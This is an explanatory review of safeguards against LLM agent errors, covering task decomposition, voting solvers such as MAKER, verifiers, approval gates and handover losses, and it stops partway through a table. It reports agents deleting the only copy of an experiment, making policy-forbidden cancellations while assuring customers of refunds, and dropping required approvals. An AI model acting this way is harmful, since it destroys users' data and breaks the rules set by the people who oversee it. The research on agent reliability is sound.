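# Safeguards Against LLM Agent Errors and the Failures They Introduce: Task Decomposition, Solvers, Retrieval, Verifiers and Human Approval

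## What goes wrong in agents, and what a mitigation can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal over several steps by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's booking database. Businesses use agents to answer customers, repair software and analyse data. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because its tools can change real records. It can cancel the wrong flight, charge the wrong card or delete a file. Developers commonly use five safeguards: they split the task into small steps, hand part of it to a conventional solver, supply documents, reject forbidden actions automatically, or make the agent wait for a person's approval. Each safeguard removes some errors but misses others, and can break things that worked before.

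### The agent loop

The model only writes text, and a surrounding program called the harness does everything else. The harness gives the model an input containing the goal, the instructions and a list of tools. The model's output is either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, for example to look up a reservation. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a step limit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to a 2023 method called ReAct and describes it as still the dominant design.

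The loop has two weak points. The model gets information about the booking database only from the tool results in its input, so it can't detect a problem that produces no message. Its earlier output also stays in the input, so a wrong assumption at step 3 is usually still there at step 30.

### Where errors arise

| Where the error arises | Example | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track over many steps | A customer wants the address corrected on all orders; the agent stops after checking one | Decomposition: separate model calls or agents handle the subtasks |
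| Faulty search or calculation | The agent quotes a total of $282 when the tool results add up to $542 | Deterministic solver: a program searches or calculates by fixed rules |
| Missing or invented facts | The agent passes a made-up file path to a tool | Retrieval: the harness places relevant documents or records in the input first |
| Forbidden action | The agent cancels a ticket that company policy does not allow it to cancel | Verifier: a component accepts or rejects each proposed action |
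| Authorised but harmful write | The agent frees disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment | Approval gate: the agent waits for a person before the action runs |

The examples come from recorded runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) reports the run in which gpt-4o, then a leading model, stopped after one order. The wrong total comes from a run of Mistral-Large-3 in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the made-up path, for which the tool that received it reported success. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the deleted experiment. The disk was full, so the agent cleared the largest directory it could find and destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

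That deletion is a consequential write, a tool call that changes the outside world in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions in their collection of 2,518 runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them, which suggests that a list of dangerous commands is not a reliable way to catch such actions.

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, invented facts or results 26%, and misread or dropped observations 11%. These percentages are rough because a language model annotated the runs. The runs were mostly question answering in sandboxes with no humans present, so they provide almost no evidence about harmful writes to shared systems.

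Errors often become visible later than the step where they started. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes, of which 45% were faulty actions. Only about a third of those actions were new errors. The rest resulted from earlier ones, typically a false assumption or a bad plan. A safeguard that stops the bad action can therefore leave its cause in the model's input. In 34 of Wang and colleagues' runs, the mistake was followed by some corrective response, but none of these responses fully removed the mistaken state. The agent would change its next action, keep the same faulty assumption, and end up in the same loop again.

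### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error makes the whole run fail. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% when p = 0.99 and about 90% when p = 0.999.

By the same formula, an agent with per-step reliability p completes half of its tasks when they are ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that a small gain in per-step reliability greatly increases the length of task an agent can complete. The paper states that this assumes each step succeeds independently with the same probability p and that the agent never corrects itself, but real agents violate both assumptions.

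A model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely, so errors at different steps are not always independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running sum, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. They then changed a chosen share of the answers in the conversation history to wrong ones. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models showed the same effect. "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not show it, and GPT-5 in that mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

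Despite that result, errors still cluster on realistic tasks. In the software-engineering runs of Rahman and colleagues, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, compared with 5.3% and 58.1% in computer-use runs. Difficulty alone may explain part of this gap, since a hard task produces many errors whether or not one causes the next. But part of it is surely causal, because a wrong edit stays in the file whatever the model writes afterwards.

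When errors cluster, the average error rate per step is a poor guide to how many runs fail. If each step's accuracy depends only on the previous step, the software-engineering figures imply an average step accuracy of about 95.2%. The formula then gives a 30-step run a 0.952 to the power 30, or roughly 23%, chance of being free of errors. The actual chance under the same assumption is 0.97 to the power 30, or 40%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

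In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because failing tests and error reports catch mistakes that the agent overlooks in its own reasoning.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of this, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b. With q = 3%, b = 5% and no recovery, a run has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps. Raising r to 25% lifts that chance to about 60%. If r stays at zero, halving q lifts it to 31%, and halving b lifts it to 24%.

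The numbers are illustrative, but q, r and b are useful for sorting mitigations by what they can change. Decomposition, solvers and retrieval are mostly meant to reduce q, the rate of new errors. A verifier can raise r, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. Verifiers and approval gates also affect b, because they can block a mistaken agent's irreversible write.

### Silent and loud failures

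Agents need a signal that something has gone wrong to recover from an error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, but they did much worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them.

A loud failure produces an error message, while a silent failure leaves a wrong result or system state without one. In *τ-bench*, for example, a fictional airline's written policy restricts cancellations, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) condenses the core of the rule into one logical condition. The agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason.

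Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy ticket, booked five days ago without insurance, because their plans have changed. None of the four conditions holds. The agent looks up the reservation, overlooks the rule and calls the cancellation tool, which confirms that the reservation exists and marks it as cancelled. The agent then tells the customer that a refund is on its way, and the transcript appears to show good service.

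A tool like this is permissive, meaning that it executes any well-formed request, even one that policy forbids. The airline's policy document warns the agent that the software does not check the cancellation rules. The software does make other checks. If the agent tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns "Error: payment not found" and changes nothing. The agent sees the error and can ask for another card.

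In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, were silent at the simulated airline: the database ended up wrong, but no tool reported an error. The newer gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden writes in the same test. Rahman and colleagues report a figure of 84%, but they call any failed run "silent" if its last step looks correct, even if a tool reported errors earlier, so the two percentages measure different things.

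### The test environments τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on agent safeguards comes from *τ-bench* and its successor. Yao and colleagues simulated a retail shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about the customer's identity and goals. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, but it doesn't score the wording. This method is good at catching silent failures, since a forbidden cancellation shows up in the database even when the transcript looks fine.

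The benchmark also measures consistency. Its metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k repeated trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. The pass@k metric common in programming tests requires only one success in k trials. To estimate pass^k for a task that has been run n times, take every possible set of k trials from the n and calculate the fraction of sets that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in four of five trials scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5. In 2024, gpt-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single trial and under 25% on all eight trials.

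*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company where the customer also has tools. The agent may have to talk a customer through switching off airplane mode, and the score depends on whether the phone then works. The two models examined by task length, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, almost never succeeded on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

Newer models do far better. In *J-tau*, by Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81 to 87% across the three English domains. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% in the airline domain, 84.5% in retail and 99.4% in telecom.

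The scores have known defects, though. Yano and colleagues judge about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. They also found that the scoring software discarded runs in which the model kept returning empty replies; counting those runs as failures lowered one small model's airline score from 93% to 29%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks in the original benchmark where the expected answer is a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that obeys the policy fails. A later revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors serious enough to prevent success in 13 of them.

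An agent can also break the rules and still leave the database in the correct final state. *Beyond Task Completion* examined 63 airline runs of Mistral-Large-3 that had received full marks despite being flagged for violations, and confirmed the violations in 60.

Small gaps between models on these benchmarks therefore mean little. Comparing the same model with and without a safeguard is more reliable, since both runs include the same faulty tasks. Even then, an agent with a rule that blocks forbidden cancellations will lose points on tasks where the answer key wrongly includes one.

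### Misses and false blocks

A verifier or a human reviewer can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a bad action that it accepts. A false block is a good action that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 1,000 proposed writes:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 950 permitted writes | 912 | 38 (false blocks) |
| 50 forbidden writes | 5 (misses) | 45 |

This verifier catches 90% of the forbidden writes and wrongly stops only 4% of the permitted ones, but 38 of its 83 rejections are mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of its usefulness, because the verifier judges 95.7% of writes correctly and accepting every write would be correct 95% of the time.

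False blocks also make up a larger share of rejections as agents improve. If a better model proposes only 5 forbidden writes per 1,000 and the verifier's two error rates stay the same, about 40 of the verifier's 44 rejections would be false blocks. Real verifiers vary widely; among the hand-written rules that Reddy and colleagues audited, the share of rejections that were justified ranged from 5% to 100%.

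The harm from a false block depends on what the agent does next. The customer loses a few seconds if the agent finds another permitted route, but if it gives up, the safeguard has caused the failure. The recovery rate measures this as the share of runs that still complete the task after at least one rejection or error.

A single success rate doesn't show any of this, so it makes more sense to ask four questions about each safeguard: which error it removes, what it depends on, what it misses, and what new failure it creates. For example, a rule against forbidden cancellations might remove the silent cancellation of the economy ticket. It would depend on an accurate booking record and a correct transcription of the policy. It would miss a cancellation that the policy permits but the customer never wanted, and it could leave the agent sending the same rejected request until the run ends.

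## Splitting a task into small steps

Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks and handling each one in a separate model call or with a separate agent. Its three common forms differ mostly in who or what decides how to divide the task.

In a fixed pipeline, the developer decides the steps and their order in advance. An airline could have one model call extract the booking number from a customer's message, another check the cancellation rule and another draft the reply. Agentless, a system for repairing software, follows a fixed workflow, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that simpler control can be preferable.

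The model can also write the plan itself. ReWOO, an early design of this type, saves model calls by separating planning from execution. But Wang and colleagues note that plans become outdated during long tasks and that replanning can build on faulty observations.

In delegation, an agent hands subtasks to other agents, each with its own instructions and tools. This adds coordination problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Cemri and colleagues that catalogued 14 ways multi-agent systems fail and found that the same model working alone often did better.

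### Why small steps should help

The argument for decomposition is that a short input contains less material that could confuse the model, and a small step produces an answer that is easy to check. If a check finds a mistake, the agent should be able to repeat that step with one more model call instead of redoing the whole run.

The evidence for the first premise is good but not uniform. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and compared two ways of carrying it out. In one, the model made as many moves as it could, then restarted from the current position with an empty history. In the other, each move had its own call, and the model saw only the current position. One move per call generally worked better, so clearing the history only occasionally doesn't give the full benefit.

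GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was the exception. On the harder puzzles it did better when it could make several moves in a row, because the extra context gave it useful information. It often got a difficult move right if it reached that move from an easier one, but wrong if the difficult move came first.

Checking and repeating are harder to judge separately, because how much a retry helps depends on how well the check works. The best-known test of both is a system called MAKER.

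### MAKER

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models at the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number rose.

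MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. The input contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, and that position goes into the next call.

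For each move, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes, meaning any in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and samples again. It limits length because long answers are more often wrong. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one long answer, the model misread the pegs and then kept contradicting itself until it hit the 2,048-token limit.

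Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have had at most one or two such steps. The researchers counted many more when they allowed long answers, and more still when their software tried to repair badly formatted answers.

The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap 2025 model that does not reason at length before answering, with k = 3. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Since every move needed at least three votes, the run took more than 3.1 million model calls. o3-mini had a lower error rate per step, but the researchers projected that gpt-4.1-mini would be by far the cheapest proprietary option, saving thousands of dollars.

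### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to outvote.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, that is:

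1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To get the chance that a whole run is free of errors, raise this to the power of the number of steps. With p = 0.99, the wrong answer wins a vote with probability 1/(1 + 99^k), which gives the following results for 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
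| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds roughly one call per step. With a third more calls, a run that would usually fail almost always succeeds. The required lead also grows very slowly with the length of the task. At the same p, k = 5 would give a billion-step run a 90% chance of success.

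Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rate on a sample of steps, then used it to choose k. For a 95% chance of an error-free run, k = 3 is enough if the model gets fewer than about one step in 275 wrong, and gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was lower than that.

The formula also shows why MAKER splits the task into such small steps. If one call handles m steps, it must get all m right for its vote to be correct, and the expected cost of the run rises by a factor of 1/p^(m − 1) for the same k. At p = 0.99, chunks of 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much as single steps, and chunks of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much.

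The number of votes needed rises quickly as p falls towards one half. With p = 0.6, a 90% chance of finishing the million moves would require k = 40 and about 200 votes per step.

### When more votes entrench a mistake

If a single call is right less than half the time, the formula implies that voting lowers accuracy. Suppose an agent has to decide whether the customer with the uninsured economy ticket may cancel, and the model wrongly answers yes 60% of the time because it misreads the policy. Voting with k = 3 would reduce accuracy from 40% to 23%, and k = 10 would reduce it to under 2%, while the votes would make the wrong answer look increasingly certain.

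The exact condition is that, at every step, no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. A single step like the cancellation decision would cap the chance of an error-free run at 23% with k = 3, even if the other million steps were perfect.

Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers swap ends on a one-dimensional board in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models got most moves right nearly every time. But from n = 12, o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 did the same at n = 15. When asked for one move per call, o4-mini failed on puzzles larger than n = 11, which takes only 143 moves. Adding more votes did not correct the errors, because the majority still chose the same wrong answer.

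The models failed because they miscopied long runs of identical letters on the board. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker to a block, while o4-mini tended to drop a red one. Positions in the Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because every disk has its own number, so the notation probably contributed to MAKER's success. The researchers had also banned tools. An ordinary program would update the board without error, as a booking database does for an airline agent, so this mistake may matter little in practice. But a database update would not correct an agent's misreading of a policy.

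MAKER came close to the same trouble at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. Some calls read the pegs from the wrong end and moved disk 13 illegally. These calls gave the same move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so exact matching counted them as separate answers, which may have helped the right answer win.

If one model keeps making the same mistake, the obvious remedy is to change something between votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which is a good reason to mix models.

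Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, looks ahead instead. It first collects several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any prediction that contradicts moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. With o4-mini, LEAD solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13 but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

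Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. At n = 17, GPT-5.2's votes so often agreed on a wrong move that LEAD would have accepted the error without looking ahead. Making a dissenting answer likely enough required raising the number of initial votes to 70.

### Tasks without a known breakdown

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER a great deal of help by defining the steps in advance and putting the full strategy in every prompt. They say they chose the puzzle to isolate the ability to follow instructions, and acknowledge that a conventional program can solve it. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, says the system "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan".

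Most work for agents comes without such a plan, and the answers are harder to compare. Two good replies to an angry customer will almost never match word for word. Some actions also can't be repeated. An agent can vote many times on a proposed refund, but it can't issue the refund five times and compare the results.

In a small trial in the same paper, the models had to find the breakdown themselves. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging, but multiplication has a standard breakdown that appears many times in any model's training data.

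Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent vendor Lyzr, apply the idea to business tasks such as processing financial documents. A planner splits the task into a tree of small actions, and several different models attempt each one. The system groups their answers by meaning before counting votes, so answers no longer have to match exactly. However, they still require each action to have one correct output, fully determined by the input, and an objective way to check whether an answer is right.

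The paper calculates that five models, each with a 5% error rate, would produce a wrong majority about 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent. It also reports an error rate of 3.4 per million and a 14,700-fold gain in reliability. That gain may largely restate the paper's assumptions, because it equals the assumed 5% divided by 3.4 per million.

*OneDayAgent* (2026) departs further from MAKER by taking on everyday requests. The model writes its own plan, an ordered list of subtasks that determines what every later call does. Each subtask can call tools and produce files. The harness keeps the original request in view throughout so that work on one subtask doesn't drift from the goal.

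That plan can contain errors that voting on individual steps would not reveal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which the agent understands the goal but splits it into steps that are incorrect, incomplete or badly ordered. For example, a plan for changing a flight might cancel the old ticket before checking whether the new flight has seats. Even if each call did its own step correctly, the customer could be left without a flight. Voting on the plan itself might help, but only if most of the sampled plans have the right order.

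### How long models now work without this help

Models can now stay on track for longer than the few hundred steps that Meyerson and colleagues cited as the limit when motivating MAKER. That limit was accurate for the 2025 Towers of Hanoi tests, but GPT-5 had already far exceeded it on Sinha and colleagues' running sums, and models have improved a lot since then.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent usually finishes much sooner than the expert would. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November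 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the achievable length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Ballerano (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as able to sustain coding sessions for days. Newer models also need fewer steps. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved one group of command-line tasks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer steps mean fewer chances to make an error, so newer models now provide part of the benefit that once came from decomposition.

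A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable, though. In METR's late 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of simulated scientific discovery, a frontier model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a scripted program solved 13. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

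So decomposition could still help, but the remaining hard tasks may be the ones that are difficult to split. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them among parallel workers. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A fresh model call for each step would lack that information unless the previous call passed it on.

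## What is lost when one step hands over to the next

When a task passes from one model call or agent to another, the second starts from whatever the first wrote down. Suppose one agent reads an airline customer's message and writes "customer wants to cancel" for a second agent, which applies the policy. If the note leaves out that the customer is ill and has insurance, the second agent will refuse a cancellation that the policy allows. The note is accurate and the refusal follows from it, so each step could pass a check that looks only at that step.

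### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. Each stage of their pipelines for maths problems was a single model call with a fixed prompt. In the main pipeline, the first stage listed the numbers in the problem and what had to be found. Later stages turned the list into arithmetic expressions, worked out the answer and put it in a fixed format.

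The researchers ran each pipeline in two versions. In one, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also saw the original problem. The model, prompts and output length limit were the same in both. The decomposition tax is the drop in accuracy when later stages can't see the original problem.

They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each comparison used the same 200 problems for both versions, drawn from either MATH-500, a set of competition problems, or GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers. The largest tax was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems when it could not see the original, 55.5% when it could, and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. Of the 20 models compared on the main pipeline, 17 had a tax clearly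 different from zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

Reducing a problem to a list of numbers can lead the next stage to a wrong answer, because the list may leave out how the numbers relate. Say an adult ticket costs $240, a child's ticket costs $60 less, and a bag costs a third of the child's fare. One of each comes to $480. If the first stage writes "adult $240, child $60, bag one third, find the total", the next stage will probably take $60 as the child's fare and get $320.

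Showing the problem again also makes the input longer, and the extra length itself might help. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the problem with underscores, keeping its layout and word count. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but accuracy on three models fell by between half a point and one point. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the tax, and showing three quarters recovered only 15 to 40% of it. That makes sense for maths, where one missing condition can make a problem unsolvable. The researchers ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, though, and they didn't test how the pipeline would perform if it spent the same number of extra tokens on more reasoning.

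The wording of a single stage's prompt made a large difference. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied whether one stage had to pass on only "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" or also "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether it wrote a list or prose. The taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points, were:

| What the stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
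|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships as a list lowered the tax on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of four on GSM-Hard. This fix takes very little effort, but it may be specific to maths prompts, because much of the tax also disappeared when the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from this pipeline's prompts.

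### Where to restore the original problem

If only one stage can receive the original problem again, the obvious choice is an early one, since the later stages depend on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem faithfully in prose, the next condensed that restatement into a list, and the one after that had to solve the problem from the list.

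Showing the original problem to the condensing stage lowered gemma-3-12B's score on MATH-500 by 2.5 points. Showing it to the solving stage raised the score by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 gained by showing it to every stage. For all seven models and on both benchmarks, showing it to the solving stage worked better than showing it to the condensing stage. On MATH-500, all seven models did worse when the condensing stage saw the original than when no stage did. The likely reason is that the condensing stage already had a good restatement and still had to discard most of the information after seeing the original.

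Bu and colleagues also tested a more ambitious theory, which failed. They predicted that a stage would perform worse with a condensed input if its prompt allowed it to output only an expression, but not if it could reason through the problem again. Before running two new pipelines, they fixed seven predictions and a rule for judging them. Four of the predictions could distinguish this theory from a simpler one based only on how much the previous stage condensed what it passed on. The results went against the more ambitious theory on three of those four, and the fourth turned out to be void.

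One of the new pipelines had two identical condensing handovers, one to a stage that could only write expressions and one to a stage that could reason. For gemma-3-12B, restoring the problem gained 9 points at the expression-only stage and 46 at the reasoning stage, the reverse of the prediction. The other three models also gained more at the reasoning stage. Perhaps the loss falls on whichever stage actually solves the problem, but in this pipeline that was also the stage free to reason, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A developer who wants to know where a pipeline loses information has to restore the problem to one stage at a time and measure the effect.

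Newer small models still lost accuracy. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but 45.0% through the pipeline, and showing it the problem at every stage raised the pipeline's accuracy by 37.0 points. The loss was 22.5 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.0 for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. None of the 21 models is close to the frontier. The loss was smaller in all four comparisons on the one non-mathematical task that gave clean results, but those comparisons covered only two models.

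Even the repaired pipeline usually scored lower than a single call, by 12 points on average for the main design. These problems fit easily into one call, so there was little to gain from splitting them.

### Notes and briefings between agents

Maths pipelines have fixed stages, but in a multi-agent system one agent briefs another in its own words, so what gets passed on varies from run to run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined runs from seven frameworks for building such systems and sorted 14 types of failure into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Misalignment includes agents that drift from the task, ignore what other agents tell them or withhold information those agents need. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what form the login username had to take,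 and the login failed.

The catalogue used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but briefings still lose information. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on building other agents. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinating agent failed to pass on a detail that the coding agent needed. The losses were concentrated in compliance reviews, where builds with a lost detail scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. Harder tasks may explain some of that gap, since they have more details to lose.

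A summary can also keep a rule but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to fixed restrictions when agents hand over work. In one condition, the summary left an unresolved approval to the next agent, so a named duty became an optional check. The restriction survived in 65.8% of 120 runs, and agents took the forbidden action in 30.8%. For an airline, this would be like turning "a supervisor must approve this refund" into "check with a supervisor if needed". The mistake is hard to spot because the second version sounds like a reasonable summary.

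Better instructions to the writer help only if someone knows in advance what the next step will need. Bu and colleagues knew that their solving stage needed the relationships between quantities, but an agent halfway through debugging a program often doesn't know what will be needed next. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) argues that a handover note contains conclusions and leaves out observations whose importance the writer hasn't recognised. The next agent might find a clue that would explain one of these observations, but it can't connect the two because the note left the observation out.

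The paper recommends storing the raw record outside the model's input and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Otherwise each summary is based on the previous one, and the omissions accumulate. Where storing the record is impossible, a longer summary is the next best choice, and more elaborate instructions are no substitute. Storing the record is close to Bu and colleagues' repair, since both go back to the original material after a step that loses information.

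### How many findings reach the main agent

In a research system, a main agent might send several sub-agents to search for information and then write a report from their summaries. Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) models how many of the sub-agents' findings reach the report. It uses existing records of agent runs and includes no new experiments.

Suppose an agent receives b findings and includes each one in its output with probability C × b^(−δ). C is the probability that it includes a finding it receives alone, and δ determines how quickly the probability falls as b grows. A single agent that receives all N findings passes on N × C × N^(−δ) = C × N^(1−δ) of them on average.

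Now arrange the agents in k tiers, with the same number of inputs for each agent. Each agent gets only N^(1/k) inputs, so crowding does less damage at each tier. But a finding has to survive k tiers, and the crowding losses multiply back to exactly N^(−δ). The survival factor C applies k times as well. If a briefing between tiers is understood with probability μ, the expected number of findings that reach the report is:

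C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Since C and μ can't exceed 1, adding tiers never increases this number. So in this model, the usual argument that smaller contexts let a system retain more information fails.

Rong He estimated C at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34. At these values, each extra tier keeps C × μ = 0.571 × 0.939 = 0.536 of the surviving findings and loses almost half.

The "per summary" survival rate of 0.571 is the share of 550 single-result web searches in which the agent's next turn mentioned the result. The data contain no such summaries. This measure counts a finding as lost even when the agent rightly ignored a useless page, so useful findings may survive more often. The model also assumes that findings survive independently and that a sub-agent's whole report behaves like one search result.

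The briefing figure comes from 1,012 of the runs that Cemri and colleagues labelled. The labels show only whether misalignment occurred somewhere in a run, so Rong He estimated the rate per briefing from how misalignment rose with the number of handovers. Only one framework provided strong evidence of that rise. The estimate implies that about one briefing in sixteen goes wrong, which is probably too pessimistic because runs that are already failing tend to produce more handovers, and because the calculation treats a misunderstood briefing as a total loss.

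Splitting does have a benefit in this model, which is that it protects the main agent's context, where an error stays for the rest of the task. If each item entering it is wrong with probability ε, a single agent's context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^N. With k tiers, only N^(1/k) items enter the main context. For 100 findings and ε = 2%, the formulas give:

| Tiers | Findings that reach the report | Chance of an error-free main context | Product |
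|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
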